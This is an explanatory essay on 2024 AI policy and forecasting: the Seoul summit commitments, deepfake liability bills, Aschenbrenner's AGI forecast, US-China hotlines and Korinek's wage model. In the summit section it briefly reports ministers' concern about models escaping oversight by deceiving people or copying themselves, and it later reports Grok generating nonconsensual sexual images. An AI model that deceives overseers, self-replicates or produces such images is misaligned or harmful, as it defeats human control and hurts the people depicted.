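| Seoul Statement of Intent | 21 May | The same leaders | A network of AI safety institutes |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 companies | Safety frameworks and limits on acceptable risk |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Work on shared thresholds for severe risks |

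The first two texts are mostly general. In the statement of intent, leaders said they wanted an international network of AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The institutes might share information about models, monitor harmful incidents and develop tests together. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes the proposed network and the growing number of institutes as the summit's two substantive results. By then, Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced plans for their own institutes.

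The ministers described the dangers in more detail in a statement that Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reprints in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They agreed that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it helped people make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The official statement, backed by 27 countries, therefore included Shapira's fears about self-copying AI. The ministers promised only modest action. They planned to work out when such risks become severe, with "the ambition" of having proposals ready for the next summit, in France. China, whose officials had met American ones in Geneva for talks on AI a week earlier, took part in the ministers' discussions but didn't sign the statement.

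The companies made the most specific promises. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu AI and G42 of the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. Each company that hadn't already done so would publish a framework before the French summit explaining how it measures the risks of its frontier models. Each would also define the risks it considered intolerable and would not develop or deploy a model that exceeded those limits, according to Longterm Wiki. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, described these limits as thresholds beyond which companies wouldn't release their models.

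### The value of a voluntary promise

The companies' earlier record gave reason to doubt the Seoul commitments. Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The Seoul commitments also let each company choose its own thresholds and set no penalty for crossing them.

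Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the scientific report for the summit, still thought the voluntary promises were worth having. In a statement quoted by Tech Monitor, he said they would need to be accompanied by regulation but marked an important step towards international governance. Voluntary promises can also cover companies in China, the Emirates and the United States at once, which no national law could easily do, and a company can make one in a day. Once a promise is public, journalists and employees can check whether the company keeps it. Kahn's report on Superalignment mattered because OpenAI had publicly promised a specific figure.

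The Seoul commitments had a clearer deadline than OpenAI's compute pledge and called for a document that anyone could look for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft followed in early February 2025, around the time of the French summit, and xAI published a draft. Some other signatories missed the deadline. More companies had joined the commitments by 7 February, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The largest developers therefore have a fairly good record on publication. It is much harder to check whether a company has stayed within its thresholds, since it runs most of the tests itself and can rewrite its framework.

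The governments' side of the agreement lost momentum. CSIS had warned that France would make safety only one of five topics, and the Paris summit was named the AI *Action* Summit. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign its closing statement. India hosted the next summit, the AI *Impact* Summit, in February 2026. The institutes first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024, but the two founding institutes changed direction the following year, when the British one became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

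### What FLI wanted

FLI's summit lead, Imane Bello, called for compatible binding rules, outside evaluation of advanced models and more safety research in the *Statement in the run-up to the Seoul AI Safety Summit* (Bello, 2024). Her main recommendation was that the safety institutes formalise their cooperation and appoint a coordinator, as a step towards an international AI agency. Governments agreed to the research and to a network of safety institutes, but not to the coordinator or the binding rules. Bello still called the summit a success afterwards.

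Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, was more critical of the companies' commitments. "Goodwill alone is not sufficient", he told Euronews, as quoted in FLI's *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit*. FLI could point to a binding alternative, the EU's AI Act, which EU governments gave final approval on the first day of the summit. The institute still held this position in June 2026, when its president welcomed a White House executive order as a step in the right direction but said that voluntary frameworks were "not enough".

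Max Tegmark, the institute's president, attended the Seoul summit and told *The Guardian* that large technology companies were drawing attention away from existential risk to delay regulation. He compared their lobbying to the tobacco industry's. The summit's agenda had widened from safety to include innovation and inclusivity, and CSIS agreed that this had diluted it. But South Korea's president had promoted the wider agenda himself, so the change isn't good evidence of a delaying tactic by companies. OpenAI also doesn't fit the tobacco comparison well, because it had warned of human extinction when it announced the Superalignment team, even though it failed to follow through on the warning.

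In the same newsletter, FLI gave a short, mostly factual account of the resignations. It listed at least six other departures since January, linked to Leike's posts, and noted the new committee and the new model in training. It also mentioned an article in *The Economist* in which the former OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley argued for regulation. It did not mention the missing compute or the exit agreements, the two facts that most directly supported Brakel's view of voluntary promises.

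### Christian Nunes on deepfakes

Two days after the summit, FLI released an episode about deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated images, videos or recordings of real people. Tegmark took Docker's place as interviewer and spoke with Christian Nunes, president of the National Organization for Women (NOW), an American women's rights group that had joined FLI's campaign to ban deepfakes. FLI's listing divides the episode into seven chapters. The longest covers legislation, and others cover ordinary victims, harm to women and "Bodily autonomy as a right".

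Women bear most of the harm from sexual deepfakes. *The NO FAKES Act is a Necessary First Step*, an article in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, cites a study which found that 98 per cent of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that 99 per cent of those showed women or girls. These figures cover only videos, so they don't include scams that use a cloned voice.

FLI's proposed remedy is to hold everyone in the *supply chain* liable, from the developer of a model to the person who shares the result. Miotti and Wasil (2024), in *Combatting deepfakes*, point out that the chain begins with a small number of model developers. A regulator can find those developers far more easily than thousands of anonymous users. In Future of Life Institute's *Amending Deepfake Legislative Proposals* (2024), FLI's policy team went through bills then before Congress and proposed changes to most of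 them:

- The NO FAKES Act would let people sue over unauthorised digital copies of their face or voice. FLI wanted it to cover anyone who offers an AI system that can make such copies "without extraordinary effort".
- The NO AI FRAUD Act would cover services whose primary purpose is cloning people. FLI wanted to remove that condition, because general-purpose models can do the same thing. It also wanted damages of at least $50,000 for each person harmed, so that a company with many victims would pay more.
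- The Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act would punish people who share sexual deepfakes. FLI wanted victims to be able to sue a developer that had deliberately or negligently failed to take reasonable precautions.

FLI also supported labels on AI-generated content but thought their benefits were limited. A sexual deepfake harms the person in it even when every viewer knows it is fake.

The third proposal is the best of these because a careful developer can comply with it. The "extraordinary effort" test is much broader. It could make a company liable for a general image model even if the company took sensible precautions and a determined user got around them. It would affect open-source models most because, as Transformer noted, nobody could yet put irreversible safeguards on them.

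A law against digital copies also has to distinguish a copy from a resemblance, which a dispute that week showed can be difficult. The actress Scarlett Johansson, who had twice refused Altman's requests to use her voice, complained that a ChatGPT voice sounded like hers. OpenAI said the voice belonged to another actress, whose agent told *The Washington Post* that the company had hired her before Altman approached Johansson. Altman's requests showed that the company was interested in Johansson's voice, but they didn't settle whether the ChatGPT voice was a copy or only resembled hers.

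Congress has since addressed part of the problem with the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It doesn't give victims the claim against model developers that FLI wanted. The NO FAKES Act was reintroduced in a longer form in April 2025 and was still a bill that August, when *Reintroduced No FAKES Act Still Needs Revision* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) argued that it still failed to protect the public. In October 2024, FLI's coalition, which includes NOW and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, had again asked lawmakers to make AI developers liable (Future of Life Institute, 2024).

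Later events strengthened the case for looking beyond individual users. From late 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, generated sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Most were women and some were minors, according to KQED. The same business supplied the tool and the place to share the images, and could have restricted the feature for everyone at once. Grok's developer, xAI, had signed the Seoul commitments, but those dealt with severe risks such as weapons and loss of control.

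Tegmark had told *The Guardian* that policymakers could and should deal with current harms and catastrophic risks together. In November 2023, the podcast had given a whole episode to the previous summit, at Bletchley, with Brakel as the guest. In the spring of 2024, FLI covered Seoul and the OpenAI resignations in its newsletter and public statements rather than on the podcast.

The podcast returned to safety at OpenAI in December 2025 with *Why the AI Race Undermines Safety*, an interview with Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company. The Future of Life Institute's description lists as topics competition between companies, gaps in testing, the effects of chatbots on mental health, and international rules and audits before anyone trains a superintelligence. An independent audit at that stage would go further than the Seoul commitments, which left each company to set its own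 limits and decide whether a model had crossed them.

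## June: Aschenbrenner's forecast, US-China hotlines and the economics of automation

On 4 June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He argued that AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2027, that superintelligence would follow within a few years, and that the US government would take charge of the work. FLI's two June episodes covered the related subjects of war risk between the United States and China and what happens to wages when machines can do most jobs.

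Aschenbrenner worked for the philanthropic arm of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX before joining OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). He spent about a year at OpenAI, on the Superalignment team. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information.

Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports Aschenbrenner's account of his firing. He had written a memo calling the company's protection against foreign spies "egregiously insufficient", and after a security incident he sent it to board members. He received a formal warning. Months later, the company accused him of sharing a sensitive document with outside researchers, pointing to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had already published a similar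 timeline, and that the company told him it fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo. OpenAI didn't respond to Transformer, so the article has only his side. He also had a commercial interest in AGI by then. The page for his June interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast says he was starting an AGI investment firm.

### Counting tenfold gains

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a tenfold gain. He counts gains in *effective compute*, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms, so an algorithm that needs a tenth of the computing power counts the same as ten times as many chips. Because gains multiply, their OOMs add. A thousand times the hardware (3 OOMs) and a hundredfold gain in efficiency (2 OOMs) make 100,000 times the effective compute (5 OOMs).

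| Source of gain | GPT-2 to GPT-4, 2019–2023 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess 5 |

Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He argues that another five orders of magnitude of effective compute should bring a similar jump, to models that outperform people with PhDs.

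Aschenbrenner's best guess of five orders of magnitude (OOMs) fits his trend if the count starts when GPT-4 finished training, in August 2022. He puts the trend at half an OOM a year for hardware and half for algorithms, which gives about 5.3 OOMs from then to the end of 2027. Over four years, the same trend gives only four OOMs, or 10,000 times. Reaching five in that time would require a training cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he calls plausible, while he calls the smaller cluster very likely.

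Aschenbrenner describes a third kind of gain, which doesn't fit in the table. He calls it "unhobbling", or changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as reasoning step by step or running code. GPT-4 could usefully think for a few hundred words, which he equates to a person working for a few minutes. He equates millions of words to months of work. He expected unhobbling to turn chatbots into something like remote colleagues.

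He also said that if his forecast proved wrong, the most likely reason would be a shortage of training data. Companies were running out of internet text, and repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. He guessed that they would get around this "data wall" by having models practise on problems, as AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, but accepted that progress might stall.

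Aschenbrenner's graphs mostly measure what goes into a model. Translating those inputs into labels such as "preschooler" or "PhD" is a judgement, since there is no unit for that kind of ability. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the case for AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. That is fair, although Aschenbrenner's judgement about the labels has held up rather well.

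### Automating AI research

Aschenbrenner thinks AGI would only need to do the job of an AI researcher to start an intelligence explosion. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he estimates that by 2027 a leading company's chips could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, soon working at many times human speed. He argues that they could fit a decade of algorithmic progress, about five orders of magnitude, into a year. This estimate is cautious given his own numbers, since he assumes that a millionfold increase in research effort would speed up progress only tenfold.

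Aschenbrenner has to be cautious about how much automated researchers would speed up progress, because they would need computing power to test their ideas and would have no more of it than the humans had. He replies that they would make fewer mistakes, choose better experiments and learn a lot from small ones. He also quotes a friend, James Bradbury, asking why tens of thousands of academics contribute so little to progress at the frontier if extra research effort is so valuable. Academics have far less computing power than the companies, so their record suggests that experiments are scarcer than ideas. The number of automated researchers is therefore a poor guide to how fast they would go, though a tenfold speed-up remains possible. Aschenbrenner allows a couple of years' delay for the last, hardest parts of the job, which would put superintelligence at the end of the decade.

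### Spies, China and the government project

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who steals the file has the model. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner worried more in the short run about algorithmic secrets, the methods for getting past the data wall. He predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. RAND, a research organisation, had already studied how to protect weights and has since studied how to protect algorithmic secrets. It considers the secrets far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

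In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a year or more in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American technological advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, and might even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before it could use them. He wants democracies to have that lead partly for safety, because with a two-year lead they could stop for six months to check whether a system was safe, while with a two-month lead they would feel they had to keep going. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could break out of it and reach superintelligence first.

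Aschenbrenner expects the government to take control by 2027 or 2028, and in *The Project* he suggests this might be a joint venture between the state, the AI companies and the cloud providers. He thinks no chief executive should have sole command of something so powerful, and that only the state can keep out foreign spies. He isn't confident that the government would do the job well.

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give one country a *decisive strategic advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* identifies this assumption as the theory behind the race. If it is false, racing sacrifices safety for an ordinary military advantage. If it is true and China's leaders believe it, they have strong reason to steal the technology, sabotage it or attack before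 the United States finishes. Aschenbrenner plans carefully for theft but much less for sabotage or attack.

### The forecast in late 2026

Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and money have held up well. Stephen Witt of The New Yorker, quoted in Varun's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), credits him with foreseeing that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget, that Chinese spies would target AI companies, that AI would hurt traditional software firms and that it would outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. Few others were as bold. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that superforecasters and AI experts had both expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

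Electricity use has grown more slowly than Aschenbrenner projected. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* projects that the largest training cluster will need ten times as much power every two years, doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or roughly fivefold growth in two years. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since one company can train a model across several sites. *AI 2027*, a separate and more detailed forecast, also predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and they raised the estimate to 75 per cent in July.

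His political predictions have been less accurate. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks his dated predictions, rates him higher on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and notes that the US has loosened export controls where he expected it to tighten security. No government project exists yet, though his forecast allows until 2028 for one.

The prediction about automated research matters most, and the two companies with the best evidence on it disagree. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress,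 even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

Both reports could be accurate. A company can hand a quarter of its research to AI and go no faster if a shortage of chips delays its experiments, the bottleneck Aschenbrenner considered most important. But DeepMind's position may already be shifting. The News International reported that in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Even by Anthropic's figures, humans still lead most of the research, so nobody has yet built the automated researcher that Aschenbrenner described, though his forecast has another year to run.

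He has since become more confident. In a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, he forecast about three years of AI progress in 2027 alone, according to *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026). He stands to gain if investors believe him. His hedge fund lost 65 per cent after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5 per cent for the year to September.

### Christian Ruhl on avoiding war

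Christian Ruhl researches global catastrophic risks at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors. The Future of Life Institute's *Christian Ruhl on Preventing World War III* (2024) covers US-China competition for 18 minutes before turning to the *security dilemma*, in which one country arms itself for defence and its rival, unsure of the motive, arms too. Both end up less safe, although neither wanted a war.

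Aschenbrenner, for example, wants a healthy lead as a margin for safety, but he also writes that it could neutralise another country's nuclear deterrent. A Chinese official cannot tell which purpose the lead will serve, and would be reckless to assume it will be safety.

Governments can reduce that uncertainty by talking, and the episode distinguishes official from unofficial diplomacy. Officials can make binding promises, but they tend to repeat agreed positions because everything they say commits their government. In unofficial or "track two" talks, scientists and retired officials meet privately and can discuss ideas that nobody has approved. The Pugwash conferences hosted such talks on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. In March 2024, Chinese and Western AI scientists met in Beijing and proposed red lines for AI development, including a ban on systems that copy themselves without human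 approval. Unofficial talks can't bind anyone, and they only matter if someone in power listens to the participants.

The longest chapter, at 22 minutes, was about hotlines. Ruhl had already written about them for Founders Pledge in *Call Me, Maybe?*. The best-known hotline has linked Washington and Moscow since 1963. It was set up after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly the two leaders could exchange messages. It carries text, which leaves time for translation and thought, and operators test it constantly. A working line would be most valuable in a case like Jacobsen's scenario, where Russia detects missiles bound for North Korea and believes it is under attack.

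The US and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. The equipment works, but China often doesn't answer. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, US officials struggled for hours to reach anyone. Kurt Campbell, who was President Biden's Asia adviser at the time, said in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

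One common explanation is that Chinese officers may have no authority to say anything until the party leadership has decided on a position, so answering the phone is risky. Another is that Chinese strategists see hotlines as seat belts that encourage people to speed, because the US can sail and fly closer to China's coast if a phone call can keep an accident from becoming a war. China has also deliberately withheld contact, cancelling several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

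Agreeing in advance on who answers and what the first message is for is more promising than better phones, which would fix none of these problems. An officer allowed to reply "received, wait for a statement" doesn't need a decision from senior leaders. Regular test messages would make contact routine, so answering would no longer look like a concession. The seat-belt objection is harder to answer because it is partly right. China would have to believe that an accidental war would be worse for it than a few more American patrols.

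AI diplomacy has developed slowly along the same lines. On 14 May 2024, American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI, in Geneva. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Axios reported that in September 2026 the US announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. A channel requires much less of both sides than the treaty Aschenbrenner dismissed, since neither has to slow down. It could still fail as the military lines have. Calling about an AI incident is also harder, because the country that calls first may have to admit it lost control of its own system.

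The episode's last half-hour covered biological risks and germicidal ultraviolet light, which inactivates airborne viruses and bacteria. Some wavelengths appear safe enough to use in occupied rooms.

### Anton Korinek on wages

Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia. The Future of Life Institute's *Anton Korinek on Automating Work and the Economics of an Intelligence Explosion* (2024) opens with wages and then spends six minutes on how complex tasks are for people and for machines. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a paper Korinek and Donghyun Suh had released that March, covers the same subjects.

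Korinek and Suh break all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, meaning how difficult they are for a computer. In their model, machines take over the simplest tasks first, then more complex ones. A task's difficulty for a computer can differ greatly from its difficulty for a person. Moravec's paradox, the subject of another chapter of the episode, describes this difference; for example, chess is easy for computers but folding laundry is hard.

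Wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to the supply of machines. Suppose one machine does as much as one worker at any task it can do, and every product needs every task. If *a* is the share of tasks that machines can do and *k* is the number of machines per worker, a simple version of the model gives output per worker as (k/a)^a × (1/(1−a))^(1−a). Workers receive a share of output equal to their share of tasks, 1−a. With half the tasks automated and four machines per worker, output per worker is √8 × √2 = 4, and the wage is half of that, or 2.

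| Tasks automated | Machines per worker | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 80% | 16 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 20 | 20.5 | 2.1 |
| 100% | 30 | 31 | 1 |

Wages triple at first because plentiful machines make the remaining human work scarce and valuable. Then automation outpaces the supply of machines, workers crowd into the last tenth of tasks, and the wage falls to 2.1. With 100 machines per worker at that point, it would have been 8.7. In the last row, machines can do everything, so an extra worker adds only what an extra machine would. The wage drops back to 1 however many machines there are, although the economy is 31 times as rich. If machines then become cheaper or better than people, the wage keeps falling.

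The collapse happens only if human tasks have a maximum complexity. If there are always enough harder tasks, wages can rise forever. The human brain is finite, which suggests that a maximum exists. The main exception is work that customers want a person to do, such as leading a church service or playing professional football. The chapter title "An industry for nostalgia?" suggests that the episode discussed this kind of work.

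Economists usually answer fears of mass unemployment by pointing to the *lump of labour fallacy*, the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed. Past automation made people richer, so they bought more and new jobs appeared. Korinek's model doesn't rely on this fallacy, since demand grows in every row of the table and everyone can still find something to do in the last one. But machines can do the new jobs too, which limits what anyone will pay a person to do them.

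Low unemployment today is weak evidence against Korinek's view about what happens when automation is complete, because the model predicts good wages until that point is near. US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is a small number for such a large economy.

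### Explosions, incomes and monopolies

The episode also spent 13 minutes on the economics of an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* considers the version in which AI improves its own software without any new chips. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, so whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly good ideas run out. This is measured by *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. For example, if the first doubling of quality takes 12 months and *r* is 2, the next takes about eight and a half months and the one after that takes six. If *r* is 0.5, they take 24 and 48 months. A shortage of computing power for experiments would slow progress in either case.

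Aschenbrenner thinks the evidence favours acceleration, which Shapira's FOOM scenario also requires. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Korinek and three co-authors show that progress in one field can speed up research in another, so software and hardware together might produce explosive growth even if neither would alone. This makes an explosion easier to achieve in theory, but factories still take time to build.

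If wages collapse, people will need another source of income. One option is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which the episode discussed for 12 minutes. In an earlier paper, Korinek and Megan Juelfs argued that society should then phase out work gradually, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs. Current welfare systems do nearly the opposite, pushing such people to work. Governments would also need new sources of revenue, since most rely heavily on taxing wages. Korinek and Lee Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests shifting first to taxes on consumption, and later to taxes on AI systems if these come to use most of the economy's resources.

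That depends on governments being able to tax whoever owns the machines. The episode's final chapter, at least 20 minutes long, covers the structure of the AI market. Training a leading model is very expensive but running another copy costs little, which favours a few very large companies. Korinek and Jai Vipra made this argument in 2023 and developed it in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025). They recommended keeping the market open to new competitors and regulating the companies that dominate it. Aschenbrenner's project would deliberately merge the leading companies, and whoever controlled it would hold both the most powerful weapon and the main source of income.

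FLI's June newsletter, *California Pushes for AI Legislation*, lists the Ruhl and Korinek interviews and recommends an article on protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. It mentions neither Aschenbrenner nor his essay. Later podcast episodes covered his main political questions. In August, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond discussed whether the US would nationalise AGI companies, and in September Tom Barnes, a colleague of Ruhl's at Founders Pledge, discussed whether the usual story about an AI race is true.
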